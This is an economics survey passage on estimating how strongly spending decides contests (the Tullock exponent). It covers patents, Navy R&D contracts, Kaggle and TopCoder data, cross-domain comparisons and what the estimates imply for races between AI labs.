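Suppose each idea has a 1% chance of meeting the standard, and one firm tries 60 ideas while the other tries 30. One of them succeeds about 60% of the time. The bigger firm wins about 40% of the time and the smaller one about 20%, so the odds between them are still 2 to 1, the same as the ratio of ideas tried. A deadline in Loury's race also leaves some contests without a winner but doesn't change the odds between the firms. In both models, an analyst can therefore leave out contests with no winner and still get an unbiased estimate of r.

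Loury's model assumes that a firm has either finished or made no progress, but many projects need several breakthroughs in a row. If each breakthrough arrives at random, firm 1 makes the next one with probability p1, regardless of who made the last. A race to four breakthroughs is then equivalent to a best-of-seven series, which raises an exponent of 0.5 to about 1.1. This holds only if the firms keep their intermediate results secret. If each firm learns of every breakthrough as it happens and can build on it, both start the last step from the same point, and the effective exponent is 0.5 again.

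### Patents and research budgets

If we count each patent as a discovery, the elasticity of patents with respect to R&D spending is an estimate of e. An elasticity of 0.5 means a firm that spends 10% more gets about 5% more patents.

In the standard study, published in 1984, Jerry Hausman, Bronwyn Hall and Zvi Griliches followed 128 American firms from 1968 to 1974. Many firms get few or no patents in a year, so a regression on the logarithm of patents is unsuitable. Hausman, Hall and Griliches instead treated patents as arriving at random, at an average rate that depends on the firm's R&D, as in Loury's model of a patent race. Their study and the larger ones that followed find an elasticity of patents with respect to R&D close to 1 when comparing different firms, and roughly 0.3 to 0.6 when comparing each firm with itself over time.

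Football payrolls showed the same pattern, for similar reasons. Firms that do a lot of research may also have better laboratories, or patent lawyers who file on everything, which inflates the estimate from comparing firms. R&D budgets change slowly, so much of the year-to-year variation within a firm may be accounting noise, which lowers the within-firm estimate. A 1986 follow-up by the same three economists found that most of the effect of R&D on patents came within a year or two. It also found that budgets move too smoothly to estimate longer lags well from the data, and an estimate that misses late effects will be too low.

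If patents are prizes that rivals compete for, a firm's patent count is the number of races it won, and the elasticity of that count with respect to spending is lower than r. A firm that wins a fraction p of a fixed set of races increases its wins by r(1 − p)% for each 1% increase in spending. The elasticity is nearly equal to r in a crowded field, where p is small, but a firm that already wins half its races would have an elasticity of only 0.3 if r were 0.6.

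Firm-level elasticities can also overstate r. A firm with a bigger budget usually starts new projects as well as speeding up old ones. If it spends the whole increase on new projects, it gets more patents but is no more likely to win any race it was already in. When two firms are chasing one invention, r depends on how fast returns diminish within a single project, and firm-level elasticities are weak evidence of that.

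Patents also differ greatly in value. Scherer and Harhoff reported in 2000 that the most valuable tenth of the inventions in their samples accounted for between 48% and 93% of the total value. A patent count gives a blockbuster drug the same weight as a minor improvement to its packaging. The elasticity therefore overstates the effect of spending on valuable inventions if extra money mostly produces minor patents, and understates it if the money produces better inventions but not more of them. Patent counts also omit discoveries that firms keep secret.

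### Navy research contracts

Contests in which a sponsor sets the task avoid several of these problems, because the competitors and the prize are known. In *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests* (2018 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 2021), Bhattacharya studied contests that the US Navy ran between 2000 and 2012 under a federal programme for small businesses. The Navy asks for a specific product, such as a compact power system for an amphibious vehicle, and usually pays two or three firms about $80,000 each for a feasibility study. The most promising firms then get development contracts of around $1 million, which last about two years. Only about 9% of the contests led to a delivery contract, which could be worth more than $25 million. The Navy almost never bought from more than one firm.

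This study measures effort by the size of the development contract. Firms with larger contracts succeed much more often, but in Bhattacharya's model, fitted to the same data, the money accounts for little of this difference. In the model, each firm's research leads to a random delivery cost, and more research makes low costs more likely. The project succeeds if the cost is below the product's value to the Navy. The table extends Bhattacharya's estimates to a doubling of funds.

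| Change in the development phase | Basis of the estimate | Added chance of a delivery contract |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's funding doubles | Comparison of firms | 17 points |
| Average funding in the contest doubles | Comparison of contests | 11 points |
| One firm's funding doubles | Model | 0.8 points |
| One more firm takes part | Comparison of contests | 7.6 points |

By the model's estimates, a firm has a 6.7% chance of achieving a workable cost, and doubling its research raises this to 7.5%, an elasticity of 0.18 (standard error about 0.07). Two rivals rarely both succeed, so the odds of one beating the other are close to the ratio of their chances of success, and r is also about 0.18. A firm with twice its rival's funding would win 53% of the contests that either firm won.

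In the model, the rest is due to chance. Doubling the research budget lowers the typical delivery cost by about 10%, but a cost at the 90th percentile is about 85 times as high as one at the 10th. If the Navy always bought from the cheaper of two firms, whatever the price, the same estimates would give an r of only about 0.10. Requiring the cost to be below the product's value raises r slightly, because small shifts in the typical cost have a proportionally larger effect on the chance of an extremely low one.

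The comparison of firms overstates the effect of money. Navy guidelines allow more funding for projects with better prospects, which creates the same hidden-strength bias. The contract amounts also include options and later modifications, so a project can receive more money because it is already going well.

The model's estimate of r, 0.18, may be too low. The model assumes that firms choose the research budget that maximises their profit, and it estimates that the winner keeps about 63% of the surplus, or roughly $5 million. If spending has as little effect as the model estimates, a firm using its own money to compete for that amount would spend well under $100,000. Actual contracts are at least about ten times as large. Because the Navy pays for the research, the budgets may reflect what the Navy will approve rather than what firms think the research is worth. Either way, the model's assumption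 about how firms choose their budgets conflicts with its estimate of how much spending matters, and the estimate of r depends on both.

The last row of the table is easier to interpret. If one firm succeeds 6.7% of the time, a second independent firm should add 6.3 points, close to the 7.6 in the data. The Navy may invite more firms to its more important contests, so the agreement could be partly luck. Doubling one firm's budget adds 0.8 points in the model, and a sponsor could fund a second firm's attempt for the same money. A company can do the same internally by funding separate teams with different approaches. Its exponent would then be closer to the 1 of the Fullerton–McAfee model than to the 0.18 of a single team with more money.

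### Prediction and programming contests

Kaggle, an online platform where companies post data and pay whoever makes the most accurate predictions, comes close to the Fullerton–McAfee model. Teams can submit as many solutions as they like, and only their best count. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, analysed 57 Kaggle contests with prizes from $1,000 to $500,000, using the number of submissions to measure effort. The contests attracted 894 teams on average, and the data contain 842,089 submissions in total.

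Lemus and Marshall treat each submission as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the team's ability. If two teams are equally able and one makes twice as many submissions, it beats the other two times in three, so r is 1. This assumes that teams don't learn, which is only roughly true. Each earlier submission is associated with a score 0.004 to 0.005 standard deviations higher, so a team's hundredth submission scores about 0.4 standard deviations above its first. Learning makes r somewhat higher than 1. But teams also take longer over each submission as the contest goes on, perhaps because improvements get harder to find, so doubling the hours spent may produce fewer than twice as many submissions.

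Differences in ability between teams account for a little under half of the variation in scores in these contests, and for 23% among the competitive teams, whose scores reach the top quarter. Suppose one competitive team is one standard deviation better than another and makes 40 submissions, the average for competitive teams. If scores follow a normal distribution, the weaker team would need roughly four times as many submissions to have an even chance of beating it. In Tullock's terms, λ is about 4.

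Regressing victory on submissions would overstate r, because teams adjust their effort to the results they see on the public leaderboard. A team's chance of giving up after a submission rises by 2.8 percentage points for each standard deviation it is behind the leader. When someone posts a score that clearly beats the previous best, the teams that eventually finish in the top ten submit about 5% more, while the others submit less.

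The Kaggle data also show that money can decide who wins but achieve little for the sponsor. Lemus and Marshall used their model to compare each contest with and without a public leaderboard, and found that the leaderboard raised submissions by 21% on average but the best score by only 1.7%. When many people are already searching, an extra attempt is about as likely as any other to be the best, but it barely improves the best result.

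By the model's estimate, the average submission costs $171, and the total cost of all submissions exceeds the prize in most of the contests. This much spending would imply an r above 1 if participants cared only about the prize, but some are probably competing for reputation or for fun.

Programming contests on the platform TopCoder are unusually useful for research because contestants are randomly assigned to groups. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 755 of these contests from 2005 to 2007, with 2,775 programmers in groups of varying size. They found that most contestants did worse when they had more rivals, while the most skilled did better. An extra rival lowers a middling contestant's chance of a prize and so gives them less reason to try. The strongest contestants can usually win without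 much effort, so they have room to work harder when they face more rivals.

These results don't give a value for r. Boudreau and colleagues measure effort by the quality of the solution, and their model assumes that the best solution always wins, which makes it an all-pay auction, the limit of Tullock's model as r goes to infinity. Chance enters only because contestants don't know how good their opponents are. Random variation in the number of rivals can't simply be used as an instrument for effort, because having more rivals directly lowers everyone's chance of winning. The study does show another source of hidden-strength bias, because stronger contestants work harder in larger fields while weaker ones ease off, so effort rises with skill.

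### When rivals learn from each other

In drug discovery, one firm's research appears to help its rivals, although all of the models above assume that it doesn't. Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson's 1994 study used internal records from ten large pharmaceutical companies, showing what each spent on individual research programmes. They found that a firm's research was more productive when its rivals were getting results. They also found that firms' investments were only weakly related after allowing for events that affected the whole industry, whereas firms in a race should respond to their rivals' spending.

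The first finding is weaker evidence against racing than it looks, because evenly matched rivals in a Tullock contest, like candidates in close elections, hardly react to small changes in each other's budgets. Ten large companies could therefore have been racing hard without their spending moving together.

The second finding may arise because firms learn from their rivals' publications and patents, or because a scientific advance makes them all more productive at once. The finding counts against the idea that rivals use up a fixed stock of discoveries, since one firm's success should then leave less for the others.

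If the learning is real, it lowers r. Suppose each firm's rate of discovery rises with its own spending to the power e and with its rival's spending to the power g:

h1 = a x1^e x2^g and h2 = a x2^e x1^g

Dividing one by the other gives

p1 / p2 = (x1 / x2)^(e − g)

so r = e − g. If e is 0.5 and g is 0.2, a firm with twice the money wins 55% of races instead of 59%. If firms learned as much from their rivals' work as from their own, spending would bring the discovery forward without affecting who made it. An estimate of e from patents is therefore an upper limit on r in a field where results leak. If rivals exhaust the supply of ideas, g is negative and r is higher than e.

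Imitation reduces what firms gain by winning a patent race, but it doesn't change how their spending affects the odds. In the standard race the loser gets nothing. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2012) instead gives the loser a positive payoff from copying the invention, because patent protection is imperfect in practice. The firms then compete only for the difference between the winner's payoff and the loser's, so an analyst who infers r from spending and treats the invention's whole value as the prize will underestimate r.

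Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured that difference for scientists, who compete to publish first. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, to identify separate teams that were unknowingly working on the same structure. The team that came second was 18% less likely to publish in a leading journal, and its paper received about a fifth fewer citations. It therefore received roughly 44% of the pair's citations. If citations were the only reward, the stake would be a fifth of the winner's citations, and an r calculated from the winner's full total would be five times too low.

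The effect was modest in structural biology, but teams there usually finish their projects even when another team finishes first, and a second structure has some value as a check on the first. A second drug for the same disease can also earn money, but a firm that loses the race for a patent covering the whole product may earn nothing.

A firm that is behind can also publish its findings to stop the leader from obtaining a patent, because an invention must be new to qualify for one. Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or perish*, criticises the assumption that the runner-up accepts defeat. Publication shrinks the prize for every firm, and the patent records then show no winner even if one firm was about to win. Firms that expect to lose gain the most from publishing, so spending probably has less influence over who ends up with a monopoly than over who makes the discovery.

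For two established research groups pursuing the same result, an exponent on money of about 0.3 to 1 is reasonable, which gives a group with twice the other's budget a 55% to 67% chance of being first. The lower end fits a single team in a field where results spread quickly, and the exponent there could be even lower, judging by the model of Navy contracts. The upper end fits a group that can divide its money among independent attempts. The exponent could exceed 1 for a project that needs several breakthroughs in a row, if the leader can keep each one secret until the end.

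## The five domains on one scale

The estimates of r from sports, elections, litigation, war and R&D run from about 0.1 to more than 3. The table lists them, along with the chance of winning that each implies for a side with twice its opponent's input in an otherwise even contest. Brackets hold 95% intervals. A range outside brackets reflects different methods or assumptions. "Converted" marks an r calculated from an effect on a margin, a vote share or a probability. "Indirect" marks an r that also depends on a guess about what the sides spent, or on the assumption that they spent optimally. One of the troop estimates is from Rotte and Schmidt's *On the Production of Victory* (2002), which covers battles from 1600 to 1973.

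| Domain | Study | Unit | Input | r | Chance at 2:1 | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | Peeters and Szymanski, England, first division | Match | Payroll | 0.48 to 0.95 (0.13 to 1.15), converted | 58% to 66% | Fair: controls for club productivity |
| Sports | Same, first divisions of Spain, Italy and France | Match | Payroll | 0.25 to 0.73 (0 to 1.35), converted | 54% to 62% | Fair |
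| Sports | Same, three second divisions | Match | Payroll | 0.11 to 0.49 (0 to 0.68), converted | 52% to 58% | Fair |
| Sports | Score arithmetic, football | Match | Goals | 1.3, converted | 71% | None: goals and wins come from the same matches |
| Sports | Pythagorean formula, baseball | Game | Runs | 1.8 to 2 | 78% to 80% | None, for the same reason |
| Elections | Jacobson, House challengers | Vote share | Campaign spending | 0.12 to 0.19, converted | 52% to 53% of the vote | Weak: doubtful instrument |
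| Elections | Same | Seat | Campaign spending | 0.9 to 1.5, converted | 65% to 74% | Weak |
| Elections | Jacobson, House incumbents | Seat | Campaign spending | 0.5 to 0.7, converted | 59% to 62% | Weak |
| Elections | Levitt, House rematches | Seat | Campaign spending | 0.1 to 0.15, converted | 52% to 53% | Fair: fixed strengths cancel out |
| Elections | Gerber, Senate | Seat | Campaign spending | 1.4 to 2.8, converted | 73% to 87% | Fair: wealth may win votes directly |
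| Elections | Shakhgildyan, House | Seat | Campaign spending | 1.1, converted | 68% | Weak: luck independent of spending |
| Litigation | Ashenfelter and colleagues, both sides with lawyers | Pay dispute | Legal fees | 0.15 (0 to 0.65), indirect | 53% | Weak: typical fees only |
| Litigation | Anderson and Heaton | Murder case | Defence costs | 0.19 to 0.64, indirect | 53% to 61% | Strong for the lawyer's effect, poor for costs |
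| Litigation | Average costs, investor–state cases | Arbitration | Legal costs | About 0.2, indirect | 53% | None from results |
| Litigation | Winners' and losers' costs, investor–state cases | Arbitration | Legal fees | 0.6 to 1.4, indirect, an upper limit | 60% to 73% | Weak |
| War | Hwang, older battles | Battle | Troops | 0.70 (0.47 to 0.94) | 62% | Weak: generals choose when to fight |
| War | Rotte and Schmidt | Battle | Troops | About 0.45, converted | 58% | Weak |
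| War | Hwang, Second World War | Battle | Combat power | 3.42 (1.5 to 5.3) | 91% | Weak: possible hindsight in the scores |
| War | Benmelech and Monteiro | Armed conflict | Military budget | 0.12 (0 to 0.24), converted | 52% | Weak: omits the enemy's budget |
| R&D | Hausman, Hall and Griliches, and later studies | A firm's patents | R&D spending | 0.3 to 0.6, indirect | 55% to 60% | Fair for patents, weak for races |
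| R&D | Bhattacharya | Navy contest | Research funding | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.32), indirect | 53% | Weak: rests on assumed budget choices |
| R&D | Lemus and Marshall | Prediction contest | Submissions | 1, by assumption | 67% | None |

No row combines good figures for both sides' spending with random assignment. Philadelphia assigned defense lawyers almost at random, but nobody knows what the public defenders spent per case. The border comparison by Spenkuch and Toniatti is some of the best evidence on campaign money, but it has no row because it measures the gap in advertising between the parties, not the ratio of their budgets.

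### Money, troops or strength

In fifteen of the rows, the input is money and the outcome is a win or a loss, counting each patent as a win. The median of their midpoints is about 0.45, and eleven of the midpoints are below 1. The estimates for runs, goals and combat power all exceed 1. Those for troop numbers, at 0.45 to 0.70, look more like the estimates for money.

Only sports and war have estimates for both kinds of input, and in both the exponent on strength is higher. Hwang's fitted formula also correctly predicts the winner in 84% of the Second World War observations, compared with 68% of the older battles. A better measure of strength could explain that difference, but so could more lopsided fights or hindsight in the scores.

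### One match or a whole season

Measuring a contest by season instead of by match can change the exponent more than switching to another sport. In England's first division, with a match exponent of r = 0.95, a club with twice its rivals' payroll expects about 68 points over the season, and a club with the same payroll as its rivals expects about 52. If matches are independent, luck gives the gap between them a standard deviation of about 11 points. The richer club therefore finishes ahead about 93% of the time, which implies a season exponent of about 3.7. With the lower match estimate of 0.48, the same calculation gives a 76% chance of finishing ahead and a season exponent of 1.7.

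Payroll decides a football season about as much as combat power decided a Second World War battle, though a single match is much closer to random.

The war rows show the opposite pattern. Benmelech and Monteiro's estimate of 0.12 for whole conflicts is lower than either estimate for single battles. Their regression leaves out the enemy's spending, so this is poor evidence against the arithmetic and no evidence for it. Even Parshakov, who studied a real change in the length of a contest, did not estimate r. Economists can therefore calculate how the unit affects the exponent, but they have not measured the effect directly.

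### Bringing 0.12 and 3.42 together

Jacobson's vote-share exponent for House challengers in 1986 is 0.12, and Hwang's exponent for Second World War battles is 3.42. The two estimates differ in both unit and input, and it is unclear how much of the spread these differences explain.

| | House challengers | Second World War battles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.12 | 3.42 | 29 |
| Both for winning outright | 0.92 | 3.42 | 3.7 |
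| Both for strength | 1.3 to 2.3 | 3.42 | 1.5 to 2.6 |

The second row converts vote share into a probability of winning the seat, assuming that other factors move the vote by 5 points. The last row divides 0.92 by e, the exponent that links money to strength. Nobody has measured e for campaigns, so the row uses football's range of 0.4 to 0.7.

Most of the reduction comes from changing the unit, which is the safer step. If other factors move the vote by only 3 points, the House figure in the last row becomes 2.2 to 3.8 and the gap with battles could vanish. If they move it by 10 points, the House figure is 0.7 to 1.2 and battles remain at least three times as decisive. The combat-power scale is also arbitrary. If Dupuy's scores were squared, Hwang's estimate from the same battles would be 1.71.

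The two adjustments can reduce a 29-fold difference to about twofold, which is less than the uncertainty in the Second World War estimate alone. These data cannot show whether any real difference in decisiveness remains.

### Caps, drafts and spending limits

Caps and spending limits narrow the gap between budgets but do not change r, whereas drafts lower e. If a cap cut a 2:1 payroll advantage in England to 1.3:1, the richer club's chance would fall from 66% to 56% at r = 0.95, which could be mistaken for evidence that money had stopped mattering.

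Proportional spending limits even out results less than a uniform cap does, because equal percentage cuts leave payroll ratios unchanged. UEFA's break-even rule, which ties each club's spending to its own income, evens out results far less than a uniform cap in simulations by Peeters and Szymanski.

These simulations assume that the relation between wages and results stays as it was before the rule. Catherine Thomas, a discussant of the paper, doubted that it would, because a rule that lowers pay at many clubs also lowers what a player could earn by moving. If she is right, the exponent depends partly on the rules.

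Even so, rules explain little of the spread in the table. None of the payroll rows comes from a league with a draft. Clubs in the four European leagues play the same game and buy players in an open market, yet the leagues' first-division exponents, estimated with the same productivity proxies, range from 0.41 in Spain to 0.95 in England.

### Bias

Correcting for bias changes estimates by a factor of two or three within a single data set, as it does for English payrolls and patents. Attributing House incumbents' entire winning record to their spending advantage would give an exponent of 3.0, while Shakhgildyan's model implies 1.1.

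Incumbents' hidden advantage remains under better controls. In *Estimating Candidate Valence*, Kawai and Sunada allow for spending that responds to the race and for candidates who choose whether to run. They still find that personal appeal and other non-financial strengths give incumbents an advantage of about 9.2 percentage points of vote share over their challengers. By Jacobson's estimates for challengers, a challenger facing that gap would need to spend roughly 2.6 to 4.9 times as much as the incumbent to close it.

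Kawai and Sunada also find that candidates for open seats are about 5.3 points stronger than those who challenge incumbents. Strong candidates seem to avoid races they would probably lose, much as outnumbered generals avoid battle and plaintiffs with weak cases settle.

Unmeasured strength probably inflates the football estimates, while selection probably lowers those for lawsuits and battles, so the true exponents may be closer together than the estimates in the table. The plausible ranges for the exponent on money are about 0.1 to 0.5 in litigation, 0.4 to 0.95 in top-division football, 0.5 to 1 in House races and 0.3 to 1 in R&D. These differences between fields are no larger than those produced by changing the method within a single field, so a ranking of the domains by decisiveness would not be reliable.

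### Patterns that hold and patterns that may not

The most common result for a single contest is a money exponent below 1, and all five domains have examples. The main exceptions are in elections, where Gerber's estimate and Jacobson's for challengers reach well above 1.

Advantages that weren't bought during the contest, such as incumbency or greater skill, often outweigh ordinary spending gaps. At r = 0.5, a rival would need to spend 16 times as much to offset a standing advantage of 4 to 1. This pattern doesn't depend on any one study, although the size of each advantage does.

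Other findings have thinner support:

- The evidence that the ratio form fits battles better than the difference form comes from Hwang's older battles. Hwang calls the conclusion tentative and suggests testing it on other wars and other kinds of conflict.
- The lower exponents in second divisions appear in three countries, but all come from Peeters and Szymanski.
- The idea that battles became more decisive between 1700 and 1944 rests on two estimates with different inputs.
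- Only election studies show money working better for one side than for the other. Contest theory can accommodate this. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) gives every contestant a separate exponent, and notes that many earlier papers impose a common one.

### Is r = 1 a reasonable assumption?

Drugov and colleagues call Tullock's model arguably the most popular model of winner-take-all contests, and write it with an exponent of 1. Hsu and colleagues do the same in their 2026 test of equilibrium play. This choice has little to do with data. Jia and colleagues explain that theorists often keep the exponent at 1 or below because they want an equilibrium in which each rival settles on one definite level of effort. Hirshleifer and Riley did show in 1992 that the exponent is exactly 1 if luck multiplies effort and follows an exponential distribution, but nobody has shown that luck in lawsuits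 or elections follows that distribution.

For money in a single contest, a value of 1 is near the top of the range the evidence supports. It fits English football with productivity proxies and some of the House estimates. It lies above the 95% intervals for New Jersey pay disputes, Navy contests and armed conflicts, and above both adjusted intervals for Spanish football. It is too low for realised strength, and it can be much too low even for money over a season or a long series.

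The damage depends on the question. If r is really 0.5, assuming r = 1 overstates the chance of a side with twice the money by about eight percentage points, an error that many applications can tolerate. Predicted profits are more sensitive. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the expected gain of each of k identical rivals for a prize R as

R × (1/k − r(k − 1)/k²)

as long as r is below k/(k − 1), and zero otherwise. With five rivals, each expects to gain 12% of the prize at r = 0.5, 4% at r = 1 and nothing at r = 1.25. A model that wrongly assumes r = 1 would therefore make entry look a third as attractive as it is at r = 0.5, and would greatly overstate how much of the prize the rivals use up.

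This criticism does not apply to some models with r = 1, such as that of Hsu and colleagues, because they apply the exponent to effort and leave the cost function open. If a contestant must spend four times as much to double its effort, an exponent of 1 on effort is an exponent of 0.5 on money. The criticism does apply to a model in which each unit of effort costs the same, because the exponent on money is then also 1.

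For a single contest between established rivals, 0.5 is a better default exponent on spending than 1, and a modeller should check whether the conclusions still hold at 0.2 and at 1. If the prize goes to whoever leads after many rounds, the modeller should first adjust the exponent for the length of the contest, because that can make it several times larger.

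## Which domains inform estimates for AI development races

The companies building the most capable AI systems spend heavily to stay ahead of one another, and several economists model their rivalry as a contest. Nobody appears to have measured the exponent for this contest, so anyone who needs a value has to assume one or borrow it from another domain. The right value depends on whose spending it describes, what the money buys and what counts as winning.

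### What an estimate would measure

The rivals could be companies or countries, and the exponent can differ between them. Suppose one country has four labs and another has two, all equally good and working independently. The first country spends twice as much and wins two times in three, which implies an exponent of 1. This is true even if r is 0.5 for a single lab, because the extra money pays for more attempts instead of larger ones.

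Only part of a lab's budget goes into the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that a lab splits its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among research that makes models more capable (50% in the baseline), safety research (5%) and serving customers (45%). A lab with twice its rival's compute would be no faster if it put a quarter of that compute into capability research while its rival put in half. Compute is the natural input to measure because it accounts for most of AI companies' expenses, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

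Winning an AI race could mean having the best model this quarter, earning the most revenue, or being first to a capability that rivals can't match in time. The definition matters in Gan's model, where the race ends when a lab builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Between otherwise identical labs, the one with more research compute always gets there first, so the exponent for being first is infinite. The commercial prize is less certain, because customers can switch to a later model. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning that prize by only 2.5. The prize is half of the industry's final value, and the labs share the other half equally, whoever wins.

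A contest for a single prize may be the wrong model for AI races. *Search Contests* (2026) gives AI labs as an example of rivals who want to beat each other but whose earnings also depend on the quality of what they find, so more than one can profit.

### Exponents in published models

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which the team with the highest score always wins. Two later models, in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), make success proportional to a team's performance or speed.

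Most of the others use the difference form, in which the gap between rivals matters rather than the ratio. Besides Gan's, these include *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Input to the contest | Assumed sensitivity | Exponent on compute | Basis |
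|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Capability minus safety | Highest score wins | Infinite, in effect | Simplification |
| *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* | Development speed | Market share proportional to speed | Not specified (1 on speed) | Assumption |
| Jensen and colleagues | Compute | Win chance proportional to performance | 0.5 in the worked example | Scaling experiments |
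| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capability minus safety | Varies | Not specified | None; hard to quantify |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Technology level | 1 and 2 | Not specified | Illustration |
| Roussel and colleagues | Capability gap | Uncertainty of 0.1 and 0.2 | Not specified | Illustration |
| Gan | Arrival date | 0.075 a month | About 0.44 (converted) | Fitted to an assumed research budget |

Only Jensen and colleagues offer experimental support. They assume that performance equals a constant times compute to the power β, and that a lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so r equals β. They justify the power law with experiments in which neural network performance scaled with compute in this way. But those experiments don't show that the odds of winning equal the ratio of performances. If the odds equaled the ratio of squared performances, the same experiments would imply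 an r of 1 instead of 0.5.

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the difference form because in past races, such as the one for the atomic bomb, scientists worried about how far a rival was from catching up. Their decisiveness parameter, m, is low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. If two equally capable states start with the same level of safety, measured from 0 to 1, and m = 6, a state that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 65%. In their worked example, public knowledge of each side's capabilities becomes more dangerous than secrecy at m = 6.

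They admit the exponent m is difficult to quantify, but suggest it can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when they would finish, and they spent far more. If AI progress becomes similarly predictable, an exponent estimated from its early years will be too low for its later ones.

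Gan's figure comes from working backwards from spending choices, as the estimates for lawsuits did. Gan assumes that three racing labs each devote half their compute to capability research, then solves for the sensitivity that makes this their best choice. To convert the result into r, compare a lab that puts 50% of its compute into research with one that puts in 25%. Their arrival dates are 18 and 22.1 months away, so the lead is 4.1 months. At 0.075 a month, the leader's odds of winning the prize are e^(0.075 × 4.1), or 1.36 to 1, and

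r = log(1.36) / log 2 ≈ 0.44

The fit depends heavily on the assumed prize. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half, the same research budgets would imply twice the sensitivity and an r of about 0.89. If the full-speed race took less than about 13 months, no sensitivity would make labs choose to spend half their compute on research.

The assumed sensitivity has a large effect on these models' results. With Gan's baseline sensitivity, the labs' race carries an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI. At half that sensitivity, the labs cut research to 8% of compute and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. At double, they raise research to 95% and the chance rises to 81%. Fudenberg and Koh model when two firms stop scaling up a dangerous technology. With the parameters from one of their examples, raising the sensitivity from 1 to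 2 raises the upper limit on the technology level the firms reach from 2.7 to 4.3.

### How closely each domain resembles AI

Five features of AI races affect which exponents might transfer to them: whether money buys the main inputs, whether effort accumulates, whether rivals' advances leak, whether there is one winner, and whether rules constrain the richest rival.

| | Money buys the main inputs | Effort accumulates | Advances leak | One winner | Rules equalise rivals |
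|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Mostly | Yes | Yes, within months | Unclear | No |
| R&D | Mostly | Yes | Yes | For a patent, yes | Rarely |
| Football | Yes | Partly | Little | Yes, apart from draws | Weakly |
| War | Partly | Yes | Slowly | Often not | No |
| Elections | Partly | For incumbents | Little | Yes | In some countries |
| Litigation | Partly | Within a case | Partly | Usually | Partly |

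R&D is the closest match. AI labs are research organisations that buy equipment, hire scientists, build on earlier results and learn from their rivals. Kaggle contests resemble a lab that runs many experiments and keeps the best one, which suggests an exponent near 1. The Navy contracts, with an estimate of 0.18, are more like one team with one large project. A big training run has features of both, because a lab tries many small experiments before it commits to an expensive one. The main objection to using R&D estimates is that most of the evidence consists of patent counts across a firm's whole portfolio, not records of who won a race between two rivals.

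Research effort also accumulates, as it does in AI development. In 1987, Harris and Vickers modelled a patent race as a sequence of rounds, and *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* (2025) gives a Tullock contest as one possible rule for deciding a single round. If each round followed that rule, the exponent for the whole race would be higher than for one round, as in a best-of-seven series.

Football has the best spending data, and like AI it has a few rich rivals bidding for scarce people in an open market. The price of talent therefore rises with demand, which keeps the spending exponent low in both cases. But many labs can use the same idea, unlike a player, who can play for only one club. A good AI model can also help build the next one, an advantage that winning matches doesn't give a squad.

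**War** resembles a race between states for a decisive military advantage in that neither has a referee or a spending cap. But the evidence on how spending affects who wins wars is poor, and the better estimates measure troops instead. Armies also destroy each other's strength, which AI labs generally don't do.

**Elections** are a better guide to AI firms' revenue than to the capability of their models. A familiar product may keep its customers as an incumbent keeps voters, and a small lead in market share can make one firm the leader, as a small lead in votes can win an election. But campaign money mostly buys attention, and voters who have already heard the message are hard to persuade, so elections are a weak guide to how research spending produces better models.

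**Litigation** is the least useful domain. AI research has no obvious equivalent to the fixed merits of a case, and the exponents for lawsuits rest on guesses about costs.

Rules matter less for AI than for sports or elections. In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

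A sceptic could reasonably conclude that no other domain is similar enough to AI development to inform these estimates. The main reason is that AI systems increasingly help with AI research, and no other domain has this kind of feedback to the same degree. Gan assumes that, for the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the race as at the start. Under that assumption, when the leading lab finishes, a rival with half its research compute is only 44% of the way along the capability scale. If the leader could use its advantage immediately, the contest might be over at that point.

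But the rival is still only 4.1 months from finishing. In Gan's model, that delay doesn't depend on how strong the feedback is, as long as the faster lab takes 18 months. Feedback therefore widens the gap in capability but not in time, and it raises the exponent only if a large temporary capability gap is enough to win.

The sceptic's argument is a good reason to use a wide range of values, but not to ignore the other domains. Modellers still have to choose a value, and most of the values in the models above rest on less evidence than the football or patent estimates.

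### Evidence from AI in 2025 and 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

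Labs with similar budgets would trade the lead often even if spending mattered a great deal, so these frequent changes don't show that money decides little. If each lead is an independent contest between two labs and one wins with probability p, the lead passes between them 2p(1 − p) of the time. That is 50% for labs with equal budgets, whatever r is, and 44% at r = 1 if one lab has twice the other's budget. Telling 44% from 50% would take more than 300 contests, or over 40 years at seven weeks each.

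Release dates also affect the count. When models improve quickly, the newest one often leads until a rival's next release, even if neither lab is really ahead. A lab can also replace its own leading model, so a lab's typical lead may last longer than seven weeks.

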